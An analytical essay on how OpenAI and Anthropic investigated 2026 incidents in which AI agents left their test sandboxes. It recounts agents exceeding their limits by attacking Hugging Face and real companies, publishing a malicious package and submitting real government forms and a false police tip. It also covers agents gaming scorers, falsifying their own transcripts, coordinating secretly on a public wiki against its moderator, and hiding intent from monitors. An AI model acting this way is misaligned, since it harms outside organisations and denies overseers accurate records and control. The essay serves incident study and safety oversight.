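By 5 July at least two groups at OpenAI had come across the message board, but the leaders responsible for the repair were apparently unaware of it. Broekema would expect knowledge to be lost between three units like these. But only eight days separated the responders' finding from the repair, so staff turnover and fading memory are unlikely explanations. The lapse looks more like a failure of reporting, the first of ESReDA's five steps.

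The repair was competent as ordinary security work. The team closed the route someone had used to gain administrator access, replaced the credentials and told the software's maker. But rebuilding the service also erased the message board, the most visible sign that the agents were cooperating. OpenAI still had the old storage, so investigators could later reconstruct what had happened, but nobody running the new tests would have come across the notes.

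The repair also did not change the models. The agents that set up the second board ran on the research model, which had been in training while the first board was in use. Staff can fix a server in a day or two, but a habit that a model picks up in training lasts until someone retrains the model or stops using it. OpenAI had already run into this problem with GPT-5.5's goblins.

The decision of 27 June resembles those at NASA in that staff saw a sign of danger, investigated it and carried on. But a single decision is not enough to show normalisation of deviance, which is a pattern. OpenAI has not published the reasons for the decision, though the on-call staff may have had a fairly good one. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so some signs of an attack show only that the test is running, and staff could not run it if they stopped every evaluation that looked like hacking.

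The message board is harder to excuse in this way. OpenAI had designed the test to keep the agents apart, so their messages to each other were a departure from the design, like the erosion of the shuttle's seals. Anyone who knew about both the design and the messages on 27 June could have seen this without hindsight. OpenAI only partly accepts this, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

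The staff seem to have had no specific limit to apply. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. But the company only started to define which kinds of model behaviour must be reported to senior staff, including unauthorised coordination between agents, after the breach. It is also deciding who has the authority to pause work.

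The most useful change is that OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the default was apparently to keep the evaluation running unless somebody made the case for stopping it. NASA had applied a similar default to the shuttle's seals.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This monitoring examines each model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The estimate may well be right, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one.

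### How much of the behaviour OpenAI can explain

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns. One is reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. The others are persistence at tasks that may be impossible, unauthorised communication, and readiness to adopt other agents' goals.

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also became more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work. These findings suggest removing the broken tasks, or giving a model an acceptable way to stop, as a simple precaution.

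To find out where the habits came from, OpenAI reviewed millions of stored runs from training and testing. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they had no legitimate reason to access, and sometimes earned a reward for it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began when it trained agents to work together. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from reading old transcripts, not from an experiment like those Anthropic used to test its explanations of blackmail.

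Without the transcripts, OpenAI could have described the break-in but not the trend that preceded it. The company has also moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, so its staff should be able to test later theories on the original model. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve the evidence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

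### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the second board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate.

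The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two, from 29 to 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to clear up questions and provide a fuller set of transcripts. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the period the researchers would study, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The review therefore did not cover the late-May sighting. The decision of 27 June was within the period, but the review covered only what the agents did, not OpenAI's own investigation process. No outsider has examined why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue, or what happened to the information from May. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their task.

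OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The researchers state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that some of their drafting and editing choices were affected by the concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, although they stand by their findings.

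Critics thought these terms were too weak. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who said the reviewers' access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs.

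The part about the wreckage seems unfair, because OpenAI had kept the old storage and gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. The part about time is better founded, because the transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The biggest difference from an air crash inquiry is who has authority. The NTSB decided for itself which 737 parts to keep and test, while METR and Redwood could look only at what OpenAI showed them, for as long as it let them stay.

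### Falsified records

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, or about 90, had parts that agents had falsified to show a different action from the one taken. All the falsification they saw was on a small scale. The researchers also reported that at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases they saw, the agents always explained this as a way to fool the automatic scorer, not to deceive people. By 13 July, the agents had not found a way to alter earlier entries.

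OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the reviewers read, but neither publication makes clear whether they are.

The small scale of this incident is reassuring, but it is less reassuring about relying on transcripts. Investigators could trust the flight recorder over the Eastwind captain's memory because the captain could not change its recording. A transcript is useful in the same way only if the agent cannot write to it, and here the agents had a motive to change theirs.

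OpenAI's technical report also leaves out the instructions that researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Anyone trying to repeat the test would need those instructions.

### A message board on a German wiki

In May, while some agents were leaving notes on OpenAI's internal service, others began leaving them on DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI had given these agents limited web access to answer research questions under time limits. They used the wiki to pass each other answers and to exchange advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions.

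Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, sets out the dates:

- 11 May: agents make test edits on another wiki.
- 24 May: they start posting on DseWiki.
- 2 June: a moderator notices and begins to clean up.
- 16 June: activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- 19 June: agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and start making backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet.
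- 22 June: the posts stop.
- 1–2 July: one last burst of edits appears, on a different topic.

The busiest week had about 650 times as many edits as the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, with about 17,000 of the posts on DseWiki and the rest on a few other sites. On 21 June, the day before the posts stopped, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki as a person would.

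The timing strongly suggests that OpenAI staff found the board and shut the agents down, although the run might have ended that day for another reason. OpenAI has not said when it found out. If staff found the board and understood what it was, someone at the company knew on 21 June that its agents were building message boards. Six days later, the on-call staff found another one and decided it was no reason to stop a test. Nothing published shows whether anyone had told them about the first.

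The wiki's moderator dealt with the problem for longest, treating the posts as spam and deleting them. This was sensible, but it could have destroyed the public record if the wiki had not kept a history of its edits. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, four researchers in a group called the Nightingale Collective, found the site while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published them with a report on 4 September.

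The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and many of the agents had chosen names such as "OpenAIResearcher". OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

Publishing the data led to more discoveries. Willison turned it into a public, searchable database, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers found more sites within days. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period the original report covered. Accounts of the incident already contain errors, such as the spring 2024 date given in an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026).

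Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many separate agents settled on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the model might have memorized the wiki's address during training, so that later agents had it from the start. OpenAI could test this by giving the same kind of task to versions of the model saved at different points in training, if it has kept them.

### Misalignment as a research question

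OpenAI wrote on X that it had not disclosed the wiki incident because it had historically "treated misalignment largely as a research question". Misalignment is when an AI system acts against its makers' intentions. OpenAI reported such behaviour in research publications such as system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. The Hugging Face breach affected the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it through the usual process for security incidents and it became public within a day of OpenAI making the connection. The company saw the wiki incident as another example of a kind of misalignment it had already described in its research.

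This is believable, and it resembles how NASA treated foam damage as a maintenance matter. Once OpenAI had classed the wiki posts as research, staff had no obvious reason to tell the public about them, or to tell the moderator who was deleting them.

A system card is also a poor substitute for an incident report. It describes what a model tends to do and perhaps how often. A reader might learn from it that agents sometimes communicate without permission, but not that they had done so on a particular website for a month, who noticed, or what the company did next. OpenAI came to accept this difference, writing in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing incidents as well as the general properties of its models.

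The explanation is weaker for the weeks after the breach. By late August OpenAI was publicly calling the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and its technical report covered the message board that agents had set up inside the company in May. OpenAI's spokesperson said the wiki would not have belonged in that report because it was unrelated to Hugging Face. But the report includes activity that OpenAI itself describes as separate from the breach, to give a more complete account. The wiki posts came from the same months and showed the same kind of cooperation, so they would have fitted there at least as well.

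In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, however, Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters cite two people who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. Four people told them that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted.

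OpenAI replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". It also said it had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and disclosing relevant incidents. Willison called the denial quite narrow. It addresses only the legal team and "the incident", not whether other people objected or whether anyone objected to a wider inquiry. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge what they saw or how much of the argument was about scope and workload. Willison also found it hard to see why a company would try to hide something when the evidence was on public websites.

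In both the sources' account and OpenAI's, the company knew about the incident and the public heard of it from somebody else. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI earlier, after the Hugging Face breach, whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. It is unclear whether any law required the report.

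A narrow inquiry can lead people to forget incidents even if nobody intends to hide anything. Investigators who are allowed to look only at events connected to one breach will file the others separately, if at all, and later readers will have to notice the resemblance on their own. The NTSB avoided this by studying Flight 585 alongside the later 737 cases.

### Six older incidents and a set of deadlines

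On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including some to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol tried during training to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. A third model made up earnings figures after failing to find the real ones. Models had also uploaded files to public websites, in two cases without asking the user and in another despite instructions to use only local files. The sixth incident, partly described in OpenAI's August report, was the use of the company's internal service as a message board during training.

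The delay for the oldest of these was about 11 months. Some of it may have come from the search, since OpenAI was still going through old records. But by the end of July, Reuters's sources were already saying that OpenAI's review had found other cases of agents getting out of their test environments, as CTech reported. One source said these cases were limited in scope and that none of the agents seemed to have left OpenAI's own network.

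With the six incidents OpenAI announced a procedure for the future. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed number of days announced |

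If an OpenAI employee thinks the company should publish a case and colleagues disagree, the employee can take it to senior leadership. The company can also issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, and it says it favours openness even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. These rules are especially good for unexplained incidents, because a company that waits until it knows the cause may never publish, and the people who saw the event may move to other work in the meantime.

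The slowest track is the weak point because it has no deadline. OpenAI says it will generally use this track for complex cases involving third parties, which describes both the Hugging Face and wiki cases. Legal and security obligations can delay publication further. OpenAI has good reason to be slow in such cases, because announcing a weakness before the other company has fixed it would invite attacks. But these cases may also involve the people outside OpenAI who most need to know, such as the owner of an affected website. OpenAI could tell them privately before publishing a report, and it said in September that it was still notifying some of the parties its models had affected.

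The procedure is also voluntary, and OpenAI's own leadership decides the final appeal. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". OpenAI chose the categories and can change them. But the published target gives outsiders a standard for judging the company, which they lacked in June. If another group of researchers finds agents on a public website, they can ask when an employee first flagged it and compare the number of days since then with the target.

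### Whether basic controls would have been enough

Many security experts attribute these incidents more to how companies run their tests than to AI. Fried and Sabin report that these experts have been warning that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. After the first reports in the summer, experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) similarly blamed preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built.

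Much of OpenAI's response supports them. After the breach, it reduced the connections between its research systems and the internet, put risky tests behind two separate layers of network isolation, and expanded its monitoring. None of this required a new theory of how models behave. A test environment with no route to the internet would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, whatever led them to try. The wiki is an even simpler case, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted those agents to write to public websites.

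The argument is less complete for the breach itself, because the agents used several previously unknown software flaws. Routine updates do not fix such flaws, although extra layers of protection can limit what an intruder gains from them. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the cause was "a combination" of missing controls and models whose abilities had grown faster than the company expected.

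The experts are probably right that better controls would have prevented most of the harm. But a team that thinks only about controls can stop investigating too early. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI handled the compromised server as a security team should, and by its own standards the problem was solved, but it had not asked why agents working on separate tasks were helping each other. A stronger barrier would have made that question less urgent, and perhaps easier to drop, without changing the research model's behavior.

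### Tens of thousands of cases

The six incidents were a small part of what the companies were investigating. On 26 September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. Anthropic was also conducting its own review.

A count like this depends heavily on what the investigators call an incident. They could count one run in which 700 agents attack the same company as one case or as 700, and they may or may not count an attempt that a barrier stopped. The total therefore cannot show how often models do serious harm, but it does suggest that the main difficulty had changed within a few months. In June OpenAI had a handful of warnings and did not connect them, and by late September the companies had more possible cases than their staff could read.

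At one hour each, 20,000 cases would take one person about ten years of full-time work. The companies will have to let software do most of the sorting, though Wijk and colleagues found AI agents unreliable when they used them to read transcripts. Nobody knows how rare urgent cases are, but if they were as rare as alerts are among NASA's reports from pilots, 20,000 cases would include about 90 of them. In late May, the case of a single agent leaving messages on an internal service might well not have been marked as urgent.

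## Anthropic's search through old transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations and began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It had kept months of transcripts from these evaluations, and staff started with 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

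In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information, called a flag. Its instructions said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company had noticed the incidents, and neither had two of the affected organisations. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

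| Model | What it did | Date | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's private information | January 2026 | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and copied user data | Probably April | 24 July |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unconnected company, then stopped | Apparently June | 24 July |
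| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | 18 July | 24 July |

### Unread transcripts

The transcript of the Mythos 5 incident had been on file for six days, and the transcript of the January incident for about seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can catch common faults but often misses rare ones. For example, if a company reviews a random 5% of its runs, it has a 95% chance of missing an incident that happened in one run. If the incident happened in four runs, as with Opus 4.7, the chance of missing all four is still 81% (0.95⁴).

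A much simpler check, an alert for any run in which a model repeatedly fails to quit, might have caught the January incident. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but a faulty setting in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run and also looked for other machines. An alert could have led someone to the transcript even if nobody had anticipated the danger that followed.

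The July search missed this run because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. The agent overlooked a batch from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the nonprofit that had also reviewed OpenAI's breach. They might not have found it without the request for those transcripts. Parker Hannifin likewise found its 1966 engineering orders for the 737 rudder valve only because lawyers had asked for documents.

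Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported on 9 September that this search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

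The search found the four incidents again, which is some evidence that the method works. A search that missed half of such incidents would have a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of finding all four, but one that missed one in five would still find all four 41% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the incidents as independent. All four happened in tests from the same supplier, so a search that could find one was likely to find the others.

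### How the explanation changed

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic took this as a mistake that the instructions had encouraged. Anthropic also found it hopeful that the newest of the three models it then knew about had stopped without being told to, whereas the oldest, Opus 4.7, had kept attacking after it recognised a real company.

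By 31 August Anthropic was also blaming two faults in the models, and it described both faults in detail on 9 September. The first is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The second is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a narrow task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

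The newest model's restraint, which had looked like progress in July, may have been luck. When researchers restarted its run from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

The operational explanation was incomplete rather than wrong, because Anthropic still believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the incidents. But it was the more comfortable explanation for a company that sells the models. If the inquiry had ended there, the obvious remedy would have been better network settings, similar to OpenAI's repair of its server on 5 July.

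Anthropic made the revision easier by publishing within a week of the discovery and describing the July report as its current understanding. The September report also identifies what the July report got wrong, so later readers can follow the change. The NTSB's second report on Flight 585 similarly marks its changes with bars in the margin.

### Restarting an old run

Researchers could not tell from the transcripts alone whether Claude's stated belief that it was in a simulation was sincere or justified, because Claude would have written much the same words either way. They therefore restarted the models partway through the old runs.

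In one method, researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen action, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted, and recorded the model's answer. They repeated this throughout the Mythos 5 run, which lasted almost 1,900 actions. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%. The answers also depended on how the researchers put the question. When they described it as a private note that no operator would read, the model admitted possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise.

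Researchers also edited the evidence just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding clearer signs of a real network, and let the model continue. This raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. It reliably abandoned the plan only when they edited the text to state outright that the machine was on the public internet.

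They then showed each piece of evidence from the run, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. This is good evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, and that the earlier part of the run had biased its judgement.

Interpretability tools, which try to detect what a model represents internally rather than what it writes, gave weaker results. One tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real in 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called them simulated. Such tools can invent things, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

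All of these methods except reading the transcript need the original model as well as the stored record, because a newer model can respond very differently. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time when it was given the transcript up to the point where it had committed to its plan, while the newer Opus 5 held back every time when given the same transcript. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5, an investigator who used Opus 5 instead could have concluded that the incident was almost impossible.

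Researchers could even question the model from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 saved during development. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights does not clearly cover such intermediate versions, although they can cause incidents too.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause. In recent models, milder forms of this reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. For example, a model might argue that it could break a rule because no test would check for the violation. The rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding such reasoning.

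Anthropic probably made the problem worse when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks meant to teach it limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable and its results on alignment tests, though slightly worse, were within the variation the company had seen before.

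In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more of the omitted practice. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored about 4.1. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the practice was a mistake, but this does not explain where the habit came from.

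Anthropic already had milder examples on record, as NASA did with the shuttle's seals. Earlier system cards had described one model making excuses for price-fixing in a business simulation and another searching recklessly for login details. But until it analysed these incidents, Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning across training runs. It had described the behaviour publicly without routinely checking for it, though this falls short of what Vaughan calls normalisation.

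Normalisation was more clearly possible in the review of training tasks. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers who see many false alarms have good reason to become sceptical, but they are then more likely to dismiss a real one. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

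### What outsiders can check

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. The terms are much more generous than those for the six-day review at OpenAI. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

Other METR reviews show how much the terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In that case, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had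 found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That reason should apply less to an account of a failed test.

Anthropic has withheld at least one incident entirely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave Claude access to internal documents and asked it to review a draft of the August Risk Report. Claude judged that an incident Anthropic had fully redacted was among the most informative about alignment, and argued that the company could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic may have a good record of the incident, but nobody outside the company can learn from it or notice if it happens again.

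The Mythos 5 incident left a public record that Anthropic did not control, because the model had published its package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) describes how a member of an online group that tracks AI agents identified the package. Hakan used PyPI's public logs to confirm that the package was created on 18 July and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Anthropic had first said that the package was available for about an hour, then for about 90 minutes, before correcting this to less than an hour. Hakan notes that such logs help only if people already have some idea what they are looking for.

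The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found a separate case in its own tests and published a report on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside an independent report. Because the institute had run the tests, the public did not have to wait for the developer to notice or disclose the incident.

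### Warnings that were never recorded

Anthropic had also failed to record some warnings. In the eleven months from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people hired through outside vendors generated about 133 million exchanges on platforms for giving feedback on Claude's answers. A setting intended only for internal use switched off the filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It also switched off the logging, so none of the warnings the filters would have produced reached a reviewer.

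The conversations themselves survived, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same systems, and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately asked for dangerous material. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

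This search was reassuring, but it could not replace warnings at the time. A warning in 2025 could have led someone to question a contractor or close an account while the conversation was still going on. It would also have been what Broekema calls a retrieval cue, marking a few conversations among millions as worth reading. Anthropic had to search everything because it had no such cues.

The gap also affected Anthropic's first Risk Report. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, the company rated the risk from its models as very low without considering these platforms. It has since raised that rating to low. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

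### Visa applications and a false police tip

In October Anthropic disclosed several more unintended actions. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

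In another test, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The police system had flagged the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the submission in late September and told the police in early October. They called the delay "unacceptable".

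These cases show a limit of the search through 481 million transcripts. Anthropic reported its results on 9 September, more than seven weeks after the police tip and about four months after the first visa applications. The search may not have covered those tests, or Claude may have reviewed the transcripts and reasonably judged a false tip less serious than a break-in. But the first scan looked for signs of internet access, which are alarming in a test that is supposed to be sealed but normal in one that uses live web pages. To find the false tip, someone would have had to search for a different sign, such as a form sent to a real organisation.

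Some of the visa applications were also filed after the July search, while Anthropic was adding new monitoring. The company has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.

### Searching without knowing the problem

OpenAI has tried a broader method that does not require anyone to name the fault in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that read old ChatGPT conversations and look for signs that a user's mood got worse. The judges then consider whether something the model did wrong might explain the change, and group similar cases. They found one user who waited hours for work the model had promised but could not do, and another who lost data because the model misread an ambiguous request.

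Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Those conversations are a useful place to start looking for violations, but most violations could still be elsewhere. If mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contained a violation compared with 1% of the rest, the conversations with worsening mood would contain only 18% of all violations (0.002 / 0.011).

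The method is weakest when a model's mistake pleases the user. Many of the worst answers from the flattering version of GPT-4o may have left people happier, at least at first. Harm to people outside the conversation can also go unnoticed. In one of Sheahan's examples, the model helped a user write a message asking someone else for a gift card, which may have been part of a scam. The judges found it only because the user seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

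A model's reasoning can also mislead the AI reviewer checking it. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the reasoning can also help reveal an incident. The same monitor caught the unreleased research model only because that model had written about the harm it had caused. Searching each transcript both with and without the reasoning would cost more, but should catch more incidents.

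These weaknesses are a reason to search the same records again as the tools improve. Sheahan found that GPT-5 was better at spotting real problems and judging their severity than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models, and concluded that o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough for this kind of audit. A better reviewer could later find an incident in a transcript that a weak one passed in 2025, if the company still has the transcript.

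### Privacy and deletion

Companies are less free to keep customer conversations than transcripts of their own tests. OpenAI's judges read only conversations from users whose settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models. If a fault mainly affects people who have opted out, the judges may never encounter it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it for a stated purpose, and gives people a right to have it erased in many circumstances. Wanting to search for unknown problems later is a weak reason to keep millions of private conversations indefinitely, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and families.

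Test transcripts raise fewer of these problems, but those from serious incidents can contain other people's data. Opus 4.7 copied hundreds of records from a real company, and the early version of Opus 4.6 read one person's private information. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions, but said in July that it could not yet release others because it had to protect the affected organisations. Keeping the full evidence for investigators means storing some stolen data under restricted access.

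A sensible policy would therefore keep test transcripts much longer than customers' conversations. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the search on 24 July would have found the Mythos 5 incident, and perhaps the one from June, but not the attacks by Opus 4.7 in April. A company can keep counts of unusual behaviour after it deletes customers' conversations, as long as the counts do not identify anyone. OpenAI's early count of goblin mentions was useful months later, when they rose again. But after the conversations are deleted, the company cannot go back and count behaviour it had not thought to measure.

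## The same training error at three AI companies

Anyone who searches old transcripts depends on models having written down what they were doing. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that some of their training had accidentally scored a model partly on its chain of thought. Researchers had warned against this for years because it can teach a model to leave things out of its chain of thought. The three reports help show whether a known lesson reaches the people who need it.

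### Why graders should not read the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores a model's attempts may be ordinary code or another AI model. Suppose a model asked to repair a program cheats in two attempts by writing the same code, which passes the tests without fixing the fault. Its reasoning includes a plan to cheat in the first attempt but doesn't mention one in the second. A grader that sees only the finished code gives both attempts the same score, but one that also sees the reasoning will probably give the first a lower score, so training makes silent cheating more likely than open cheating.

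Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, recalled that people inside the company had speculated about this since 2023 and probably earlier. OpenAI published evidence in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read the reasoning of another as it worked on programming tasks, and found that this could catch cheating far better than watching only actions and outputs. But according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and the models learned to hide their intent.

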